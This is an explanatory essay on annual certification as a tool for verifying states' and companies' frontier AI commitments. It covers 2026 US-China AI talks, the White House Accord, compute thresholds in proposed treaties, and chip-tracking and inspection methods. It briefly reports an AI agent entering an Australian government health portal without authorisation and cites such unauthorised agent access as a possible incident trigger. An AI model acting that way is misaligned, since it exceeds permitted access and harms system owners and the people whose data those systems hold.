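# Annual certification of compliance with frontier AI commitments

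## What annual certification is and where AI diplomacy stands

Annual certification of compliance makes cooperation between states depend on a formal yearly finding that a partner has kept its promises. If the finding is favourable, trade, technology transfers or joint work continue for another year; otherwise, some or all of it stops. Governments have used versions of this in drug control, aviation and nuclear cooperation. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of developing them, certification would tie chip sales, market access or joint research to each state's record of keeping its commitments. A commitment here is anything a state or company has promised to do or not to do.

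Annual certification is meant to address two problems with agreements between rivals. First, a government that makes its companies test a model for months before release gives up an advantage. It may accept that loss if its rival does too, but officials who cannot verify this and suspect that they alone are holding back will soon stop. Second, a state that receives its whole reward when it signs, such as a large shipment of chips, loses little by breaking its word afterward, because nobody can take the chips back. Certification requires someone to review the evidence every year and releases the reward in yearly portions, so the state always has a future portion to lose.

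### The yearly cycle

Frontier models are made in training runs, computations that adjust a model's internal numbers over weeks or months using very large amounts of data. These runs use AI chips, processors that perform many simple calculations at once. Companies install tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centres, which supply electricity and cooling. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible round figure for mid-2020s hardware, performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ in a day. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 100,000 such chips about 290 days, or a million of them about a month. Activity on that scale needs buildings and power lines, which outsiders can look for.

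Now take two invented states. State A makes AI chips, and state B wants to buy them.

1. Commitment. B promises that nobody on its territory will start a training run above 10²⁷ FLOP without telling A thirty days beforehand. The two governments rewrite the promise as a criterion, a test that B can pass or fail: did any run above the threshold begin in the past year without thirty days' notice?
2. Evidence. Each January B hands over a declaration, its own statement of its large data centres, its chips and its training runs. A's inspectors visit some of the sites, and A's analysts set the declaration beside satellite pictures and export records.
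3. Judgement. By 1 March a named official in A decides whether B met the criterion.
4. Consequence. If the official signs the certificate, A's companies may ship B up to 200,000 chips over the next twelve months. Without a signature the export licences lapse.
5. Renewal. The certificate runs out on the following 1 March, and B has to earn the next one on that year's evidence.

The default in this example favours caution, since the sales end if nobody acts. A treaty could instead let sales continue until an official in A objects. The official would then have to accuse B openly to stop them, and diplomats have many reasons to put off an accusation.

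Monitoring, verification and compliance judgement are different parts of the work, though people use the terms interchangeably. Suppose that one of A's satellites photographs a new building with large cooling units outside a city in B. Taking the picture is monitoring, the collection of information on what a party does. Verification begins when analysts use the picture to check a claim that B has made. B's declaration lists no data centre at that address, so they ask for an explanation or a visit. If the building holds AI chips and B should have listed it, it is an undeclared facility. The compliance judgement is A's decision about whether anyone inside started a run above the threshold without notice. A has to make it on whatever evidence it has, and the photograph does not show what the chips have computed.

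Certification is a formal, dated judgement of compliance to which a rule attaches consequences. The rule distinguishes it from the compliance judgements that intelligence services make about foreign governments all the time, often without consequence. The person or body that issues or withholds the certificate is the certifier, and refusal or withdrawal is decertification. A waiver is a legal power to continue cooperation when the certifier has withheld the certificate. For example, A's president might let the chips ship anyway because A needs B's help in a war elsewhere, and the negative finding would stay on the record. An official who instead signs the certificate for that diplomatic reason makes a false statement about B's conduct, and next year's judgement starts from an inaccurate record.

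A small calculation shows how much depends on the quality of the judgement. Let *g* be what B gains in a year by breaking its promise, and *v* the value to B of a year's cooperation. Let *d* be the chance that B loses the cooperation if it cheats, and *f* the chance that it loses the cooperation although it was honest. An honest B can expect (1 − *f*)*v*, and a cheating B can expect *g* + (1 − *d*)*v*. Honesty pays when

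(*d* − *f*) × *v* > *g*.

Suppose cheating is worth 10 to B and cooperation is worth 50. If A stops the chips in half the cases where B cheats and wrongly stops them in a tenth of the years when B is honest, the left side is 20 and B does better to keep its word. If A catches only a quarter of the cheating and wrongly stops the chips just as often, the left side falls to 7.5 and B does better to cheat. A certifier who decides according to current politics brings *d* and *f* close together, and then even a very large penalty gives B almost no reason to comply. Waivers also lower *d* if B can foresee them. This calculation omits many things, including B's reputation and anything A has promised in return, but it shows why a harsh penalty cannot make up for a certifier who cannot tell cheating from honesty.

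Three types of certificate are possible, depending on who signs and whose conduct is certified. First, one state can certify another, as in the example, and as American presidents have long done with countries on drug-trafficking routes. This can be fast because a single government controls both the finding and the penalty, but that government also competes with the state it is judging. Second, an international body can certify states. The International Atomic Energy Agency comes close to this when it reports each year on whether states have kept their declared nuclear material in peaceful use. Such a body has no chips of its own to withhold, so its members would have to agree beforehand on the consequences of its findings. Third, an auditor can certify a company, for example by confirming that it ran the safety tests it had promised. This certificate could serve as evidence about the state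 where the company works, but it would not cover a government's own secret project or a firm that never hired an auditor.

### The United States and China in 2026

American and Chinese developers build most of the world's frontier models, so a certification regime without the two countries would miss most frontier development. Their governments moved towards regular talks on AI in 2026. During President Trump's visit to China in May, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first round took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

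The presidents then met in Washington in late September and agreed on two measures. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, they would "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and set up a China-US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House described much the same outcomes but called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for it.

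Neither text defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Experts have since proposed different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, told VOA that one likely trigger was an autonomous AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online by itself, gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that entered a government database without damaging anything would meet Triolo's threshold but might well fall short of Chan's. Australia has reported such a case, saying that an agent from the American developer OpenAI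 breached a government health data portal. Until the two governments agree on a threshold, neither can show that the other broke the agreement by failing to report an incident.

The channel also lacks a source of evidence. Triolo thought both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to them. A government that does not hear of an incident from its own companies has nothing to pass on, and its counterpart cannot tell whether it is unaware of the incident or hiding it.

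In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He also expected a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide and that they would go on competing. Everything on his list is an exchange of information. Two governments can exchange testing methods without committing to use them, so these exchanges alone would give them no commitments to certify.

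Trump had put the limits more bluntly after the September summit, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that, since it led China by at least a year, he was "not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). That position makes certification awkward, because a government that believes it is well ahead has the most to hide from inspectors, yet Washington could hardly ask for evidence from Chinese data centres without offering some from its own.

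The two presidents next met on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The meeting changed the tone more than the substance. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China promised greater cooperation on AI in its readout, but that the two sides announced no major breakthrough. Press accounts from that week describe the presidents' conversation but mention no separate session of the AI dialogue.

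Chips are the benefit that a certificate could most obviously govern, but the Chinese readout did not mention them, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* pointed out. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Washington thus already widens and narrows China's access to computing power, but does so unilaterally, without any formal finding on whether China has kept a promise about AI.

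After the trip, Trump and Bessent made two larger claims. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The same day Bessent said on television that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

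The military understanding is the closest thing to a commitment about conduct that the two governments have discussed, but it is still far from being a criterion. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes it, so its wording rests on one participant's recollection. Xi's published remark about human control is compatible with it but much vaguer. The governments would still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough, including whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation after two seconds was "involved." Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

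As of December 2026, the United States and China have no certification regime for AI commitments. The outcomes of their three summits that year, as the press and official readouts describe them, include no criterion, no duty to submit evidence, no certifier and no rule that makes a benefit depend on a finding. Coverage of the talks mentions no such regime between other states either. Chan, speaking to AFP before the Shenzhen meeting, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. Both men spoke before the announcement of joint guardrails, which went further than anything Trump had accepted in September. Nobody has published the details needed to judge whether the announcement should change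 their forecasts.

A proposal in Congress goes further towards verification than anything the US and Chinese governments have agreed. In September, Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley of California put forward a bill on binding and verifiable AI safeguards with China, according to the Indian news agency IANS. Under the bill, the State Department and other agencies would negotiate safeguards covering model testing, independent audits, transparency, incident reporting and verification of compliance. The talks would focus on loss of human control over AI, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and on major cyber dangers. The bill would also remove legal barriers that keep American AI safety experts from narrowly defined discussions with Chinese counterparts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would receive $100 million to bring together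 experts to develop common standards for testing and verification. Liccardo argued that this technical work has to begin before political leaders can usefully negotiate. He also said that Americans should talk to China because of the danger, as they once talked to the Soviet Union, and that doing so does not require trust.

The bill would begin a negotiation without setting the terms of an agreement. IANS's account of it includes no yearly certificate and no penalty for a state that breaks its commitments. The State and Commerce departments would send Congress monthly updates on the progress of the talks, but not on China's conduct. The bill could also make later verification harder, because it would bar participants from sharing proprietary intellectual property, sensitive security information or anything that would help a rival copy a model's abilities into a smaller one. This restriction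 is easy to justify, but some of the best evidence of what a company has trained, and how it tested the result, is in records the company would consider proprietary. Negotiators would have to find ways to test compliance without disclosing those records.

The bill has little time left to pass in its present form. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and somebody will have to reintroduce it. The Democrats, who won both chambers in the 3 November elections, will then control the agenda. Trump and Xi expect to meet in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

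## Writing AI commitments that can be certified

Anyone who negotiates AI safeguards with China, under the Liccardo-Kiley bill or otherwise, will have to write them down, and a certifier can judge compliance only with what is written. A certifier couldn't check a promise to "develop AI responsibly" because it doesn't specify what that requires.

B's promise in the invented example has the five parts that a criterion needs. B is the named actor and answers for everyone on its territory, so it cannot blame a private company. Its duty is to give notice, the threshold is 10²⁷ FLOP, and the date is thirty days before the run starts. The observable sign of breach is a large group of chips working on one job for months while A has no notice on file. If the promise had no date, B could send its notice after the run had finished, and without a threshold the two governments would argue every year about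 which runs were big enough to require notice.

The observable sign is the hardest part to draft. A must have a realistic chance of seeing it, and it should rarely appear when B has kept its word. Heavy electricity use at a data centre fails the second requirement, because a company that only serves a popular chatbot also uses a lot of electricity.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page statement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump posted it on his social network that night, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord concerns companies rather than states, but unlike the US-Chinese understandings on guardrails and military AI, it has a published text, so anyone can test its wording.

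Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of that text, which describes four "layers of controls and audits". Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they do what their developers intend) and make sure the models do not hack other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an independent external auditor or evaluator. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

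Connor Martin negotiated stricter agreements with companies as deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, he writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (2026). That means the agreement must reduce the risk if the company complies, and somebody must be able to check whether it does. Information must keep arriving between checks, and the company must face consequences if it doesn't comply. Martin judged the Accord by this standard and concluded that it leaves others to create these conditions.

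Martin objects most to the words "believe" and "should" in the signatories' statement that they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. He thinks any government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement because nobody can prove such a statement false. A company with no external auditor could still believe it should have one. He finds the firmer "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

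The Accord's last sentence is somewhat stronger than this criticism suggests. It reads in part "each of our companies are committed to doing this", and a company that had done nothing would struggle to explain that away. But the sentence sets no deadline, and "this" refers to controls that the signatories left vague. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist cited in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, pointed out that the Accord doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls", or propose a way to measure them.

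The Accord's effectiveness is also doubtful because it does not change companies' incentives. Slowing down to work on safety means moving money, staff and computing power away from products that customers pay for. Martin argues that companies have a business reason to do this only when extra spending on safety pays as well as extra spending on more capable models. According to a leaked filing he cites, Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion. Under the Accord, *g* in the earlier inequality stays as large as before, and a company that ignores the Accord has no *v* to lose. The Associated Press also noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

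Verification would be difficult too. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies agreed on no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that they can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Observers already differ over what the companies promised. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, says they agreed to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle, which would go beyond the voluntary pledges that the Biden administration obtained in 2023. The published third layer provides for "independent assessments" but does not mention embedding or whistleblowing. A certifier who adopted Sanger's reading might fail a company that a more literal certifier would pass.

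The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so nobody outside the company would receive regular information. The Accord also sets no consequence for ignoring it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort.

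Some of this would be easy to fix. Whether a company has an independent board committee is a yes-or-no question, so the fourth layer needs little more than a deadline and a definition of independence. The third layer could read: "By 31 March each year, every signatory that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP in the previous calendar year shall deliver to the Commerce Department a report by an auditor from the agreed list, covering every control in the annex." An official could then tell on 1 April which companies had complied. The report might still be superficial, so the annex would also have to specify which records and staff the auditor can have access to.

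### Six promises rewritten as criteria

The table does the same for six promises states might make to each other. Its numbers are illustrative, and A again certifies B's conduct. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model.

| Commitment | Criterion | Observable sign of breach | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training compute | Between 1 January and 31 December, nobody in B trains a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total. | One job occupies far more chips, or runs far longer, than B's declaration can explain. | Does later fine-tuning count? Does the compute that another model used to write the training data? |
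| Chip inventory | By 31 January, B declares the location, type and owner of every AI chip at sites that hold more than 1,000. | Inspectors count more chips than B declared, or a manufacturer's sales records include chips that B left out. | Did B hide the chips, or did a dealer move them without its knowledge? |
| Testing before release | No company in B releases a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP until thirty days after a named testing body receives it. | Customers can use the model before the thirty days are over. | Is an update a new model? Is use inside the company a release? |
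| Protection of model weights | By 30 June, every developer of such a model in B passes a break-in test by an agreed outside team. | The developer has no pass on file, or a copy of the weights turns up elsewhere. | If spies rob a developer that passed, has B broken its promise? |
| Incident notification | B tells A within 72 hours of learning that an AI agent run from B has entered a computer system in A without permission. | A's investigators trace a break-in to B, and no notice has arrived. | When did B learn of it? Did the agent act alone, or did a person direct it? |
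| Ban on a line of research | From 1 January, nobody in B develops AI systems that design and train their successors without human approval. | A publication, a grant or an employee's testimony describes such work. | How much human approval is enough? Does work on making such systems safe count? |

The criteria for testing and incident notification would help a certifier most, because meeting them depends largely on whether a document arrived before a certain event. The notification rule also settles the disagreement between Triolo and Chan, because it applies even when an incident causes no damage. An agent that only entered a government health portal, as in the Australian case, would trigger it.

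The weights criterion has a gap that better drafting cannot fully close. A theft may never be discovered, so the criterion tests the developer's precautions, and a certifier could truthfully pass a developer whose model a foreign intelligence service had already copied. The research ban is even weaker, because it contains no number and a small team can work on an idea for months without leaving much for outsiders to notice.

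Both governments also have to know where the threshold is. An executive order by Trump directs the National Security Agency, working with other agencies, to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to set the point at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", subject to government review before release. Just Security criticises the order because the review is voluntary. Even a mandatory review would be useless in a treaty if the threshold stayed secret, because China could not tell which American models required it.

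### Thresholds in two proposed treaties

Treaty drafters usually choose training compute as the threshold because people can count it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the alternatives and their problems. For example, training data quality has no standard measure, and a model's abilities are hard to predict before training. Compute is only a rough stand-in for danger, but it tends to rise with capability, and it depends on chips from a concentrated supply chain.

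Proposals and rules that use compute as their measure set different thresholds. The international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare begin regulation at 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, so the strictest and the loosest differ by a factor of 10,000. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk, and President Biden's executive order, which Trump later revoked, required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP.

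*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. The draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they want to postpone it until developers can build it safely, which might take decades.

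Member states would also have to locate their existing AI chips, track new ones and let monitors confirm how owners use them. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that could change the thresholds. Penalties would begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans and could extend to disrupting a dangerous project.

The upper threshold is very strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the agreement would forbid companies from repeating training runs they had completed by 2025. They chose a low number because nobody knows at what scale dangerous abilities appear, and a limit set too high could be disastrous. They accept that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, that the United States would lose its lead, and that verification could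 leak sensitive information. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

The compute thresholds are clear criteria, but the draft's research restrictions are much less clear. They cover work that advances towards superintelligence or endangers verification, and states would check them partly through interviews and whistleblowers. A researcher who finds a more efficient way to train a medical model may also have found a more efficient way to train other kinds of model. The agreement would need a list of forbidden methods, which someone would have to keep up to date.

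Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would allow development above a compute threshold under supervision. Once a developer crossed the threshold, auditors would examine the model and the company's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

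A number therefore triggers an audit, but a pause depends on an opinion about risk. Britain's institute has cautioned that current tests cannot certify a system as safe, and two national institutes could interpret the same results differently. Drafters could avoid part of this problem by requiring a pause whenever a developer misses an audit or refuses the auditors access, because anyone can establish those facts without settling how dangerous the model is.

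### How a fixed compute limit ages

A fixed limit becomes more permissive every year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less calculation. Suppose that efficiency improves *k*-fold a year. A capability that needs *C* FLOP today will need

*C* / *k*ᵗ

after *t* years. For a capability that now takes 10²⁷ FLOP, the results are:

| Years from now | FLOP needed if *k* = 3 | FLOP needed if *k* = 6 |
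|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ |

Three years later, the run that used 100,000 chips for about 290 days would need roughly 3,700 chips for the same time at the slower rate and 460 at the faster. B could then train the model that originally worried A without sending notice, and it would still deserve its certificate.

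Nobody knows *k* precisely. Ho and colleagues (2024), whose research MIRI's draft cites, estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of five to fourteen months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Threefold is close to their central estimate, and sixfold is just above their range. Their data end in 2023, so they don't cover the current rate of improvement. AI systems that do AI research could raise the rate, and a ban on such research might lower it if states could enforce the ban.

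MIRI's thresholds would become outdated in the same way. A developer who started from DeepSeek-R1's methods and stayed at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit could match that model after about fifteen months if *k* is 3, or about nine if it is 6. Work that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would drop below 10²², where no approval or monitoring applies, after 4.2 years if *k* is 3, or 2.6 if it is 6. The draft therefore restricts research as well as compute. A cap on compute alone will not pause AI development because training data and algorithms keep improving, as Finke (2026) also observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

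The parties could lower the limit as efficiency improves. One proposal in the review by Scholefield and colleagues would have states meet at least once a year to reconsider it, and another analysis recommends revising it every couple of months. Over two months, efficiency would improve by about 20 per cent if it triples each year and 35 per cent if it grows sixfold. But every revision needs consent, and a state whose companies have just found a better method has a reason to refuse. A treaty could instead divide the limit by three each year unless the parties agree otherwise. If efficiency actually improved sixfold a year, the capability allowed under the limit, measured in today's compute, would still double annually and be eight times as great after three years.

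Lower limits are also harder to check. With the chips from the earlier example, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 1,000 chips about a month, and one of 10²² takes a single eight-chip server about five weeks. A limit that is lowered as training becomes more efficient will eventually apply to runs on machines that fit in an office.

### Who may change a limit, and when it should end

Companies can change their own commitments at will. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to its models' abilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

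Anthropic was free to amend its own policy, and a developer that pauses alone does lose ground to its rivals. But the revision shows the danger of a criterion such as "every developer shall follow its published safety policy". A company could pass the day before a revision like this and the day after, although its promise had become much weaker. The new condition is also harder to judge. To decide whether Anthropic should have paused, a certifier would need to know how far ahead it was, which depends partly on models its competitors have not released.

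A certification agreement could avoid this by attaching a dated copy of each policy and judging the whole year's conduct against that copy. A company could tighten its policy at any time, but a looser version would count only after the other government had accepted it.

States will also want a way to lift or relax a limit, since a permanent one could block useful AI long after the danger had passed. Finke examined arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found that none specifies criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly regulate how a single state may leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. He calls a condition for raising an AI limit a relaxation condition, and wants it to track the real level of risk, leave no doubt about when the parties have met it, preserve their sovereignty and have good precedents.

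These aims conflict. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer, and developers who expect the limit to lapse can prepare for a burst of training the next day. A council of experts could judge the risk itself, but governments might reject its view of which risks matter or how much caution they deserve. Finke recommends combining the two. The limit would last for a fixed period, and when it ended, an organisation founded at its start would specify the conditions for safe development. This postpones the hardest drafting until more evidence is available, but states would sign without knowing what they must later show to have the limit raised.

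Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. He considers a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before that country caught up. If data centres could be built faster, the notice period would need to be shorter.

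Such a clause needs care when the certificate releases benefits for a whole year. If A signed on 1 March and B gave notice the next day, B would be free of its promise in early July. By then A's companies, shipping at an even pace, would have delivered about 67,000 of the year's 200,000 chips. To prevent this, the agreement could suspend deliveries on the day a state gives notice.

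## Collecting evidence on chips, data centres and training runs

A state that means to cheat will not give notice of withdrawal. It will stay in the agreement, hand over its declaration each January and leave something out. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divide the checking into four claims:

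- B's declared runs happened as B described them.
- Those runs obeyed the rules.
- B's declared data centres did no other large piece of work.
- B has no large group of chips outside the declaration.

B needs to get only one false claim past A, and it will choose the one that A checks worst. Excellent sensors in every declared data centre offer little protection if A cannot find undeclared ones. The evidence comes from different points in a chip's life, beginning with its manufacture.

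### Counting chips from the factory onwards

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so A can start by counting chips where they are made. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Monitors in these plants would log each finished chip. Inspectors would then identify the first buyer from the manufacturers' sales records and look for a random sample of chips where the owners say they are. If this chain of evidence has no gaps, A can tell how many chips B has and who holds them, but not what the chips compute.

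B could evade the count by buying through dealers in third countries or diverting shipments on the way. It could also try to build a secret factory, though Koopmanschap and Barten consider that infeasible for now because the plants are so large and complex. They expect tracking new chips could work today, but they studied only its technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other's tracking. For tracking between those two countries, monitors would also need access to China's own chip factories.

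Chips sold before the agreement are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Further work could probably trace many of these, leaving something like a million chips unaccounted for. That would put a rough ceiling on the size of any hidden cluster, but a million chips could still finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month.

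### Checking where chips are

A chip can also help prove its location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this would work. Servers at known places send the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a private key (a secret number stored inside it), and each server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is therefore at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers together narrow down the region. Whoever holds the chip can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner.

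The method's weak point is the key, because if B's engineers extract it, a cheap computer in the permitted region can answer in the chip's place while the chip works somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart therefore think the method probably needs better chip security than manufacturers now provide. Even a secure check would locate a chip only roughly. It could show that a chip sold to B had left the country, but a chip in an undeclared building fifty kilometres from the declared one would probably pass.

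In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI processors and tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the department may choose among several kinds, including on-site audits and location pings, so the Act would not necessarily require timed replies.

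The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether such checks are practical. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not answer requests to confirm his account. The company has since said it will require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its location-tracking technology, which suggests that at least some version of it works.

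As of early December 2026 the bill was not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose approval it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it still had to pass this one. If it does, A's real-world counterpart will have a new source of evidence on exported American chips, but not on chips that China makes for itself.

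### Inspecting the declared sites

Inspectors can count the chips in a building, compare their identity numbers with the declaration and check the floor plan for hidden rooms. Between visits, sealed cameras can record whether anyone carries chips in or out. These inspections establish what equipment is present and require no new technology. Scher and Thiergart think the inspections could begin immediately if B opened its data centres.

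The obvious way for B to evade detection is to remove the evidence before inspectors arrive. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, criticises the Chip Security Act because the audits in the committee's text are "periodic", so an owner could predict them. Rehman wants random or very short-notice inspections, as in nuclear safeguards.

A will rarely have enough inspectors to visit every site, so it needs to know what a sample can reveal. Suppose B has declared *N* sites, *D* of them are in breach, and A inspects *n* chosen at random. Write C(*N*, *n*) for the number of ways to choose *n* sites out of *N*. Of these selections, C(*N* − *D*, *n*) contain only honest sites. The chance that A visits at least one site in breach is therefore

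1 − C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*).

With 40 declared sites, 4 in breach and 10 inspections, the fraction reduces to (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or about 0.30, so A has a 70 per cent chance of finding a breach. The table gives the result for other numbers of breaches and inspections.

| Sites in breach, out of 40 | 5 inspections | 10 inspections | 20 inspections | 30 inspections |
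|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 24% | 44% | 76% | 94% |
| 4 | 43% | 70% | 95% | 99.8% |

These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a breach and that B has declared every site. If inspectors recognise a breach only half the time, the probability of finding at least one of the four falls from 70 to 42 per cent with ten inspections, and from 95 to 69 per cent with twenty. If the breach is at a forty-first site that B never declared, A has no chance of finding it even if it inspects all forty declared sites.

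A secret training run would probably put B in the table's first row, because one very large site is the easiest place to do it. A should therefore take size into account when choosing which of the forty sites to inspect. At the speed used in the earlier example, completing 10²⁷ FLOP within a year takes about 79,000 chips. If only six sites are that large, A can inspect all six and use its remaining visits for a random sample of the others, in case B has linked several smaller sites together. The random sample is more useful for checking the chip inventory in the earlier table of criteria, because an undercount could occur at any site.

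### Recording a cluster's traffic and re-running samples

An inspector cannot tell what chips are computing by looking at them. Cloud companies' billing records give a first indication, because they show how many chips each customer used and for how long. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the readiness of twenty hardware-based methods and counts these records among the few that governments could use now. But these records don't cover companies that own their chips, and a customer can split a large job among several providers.

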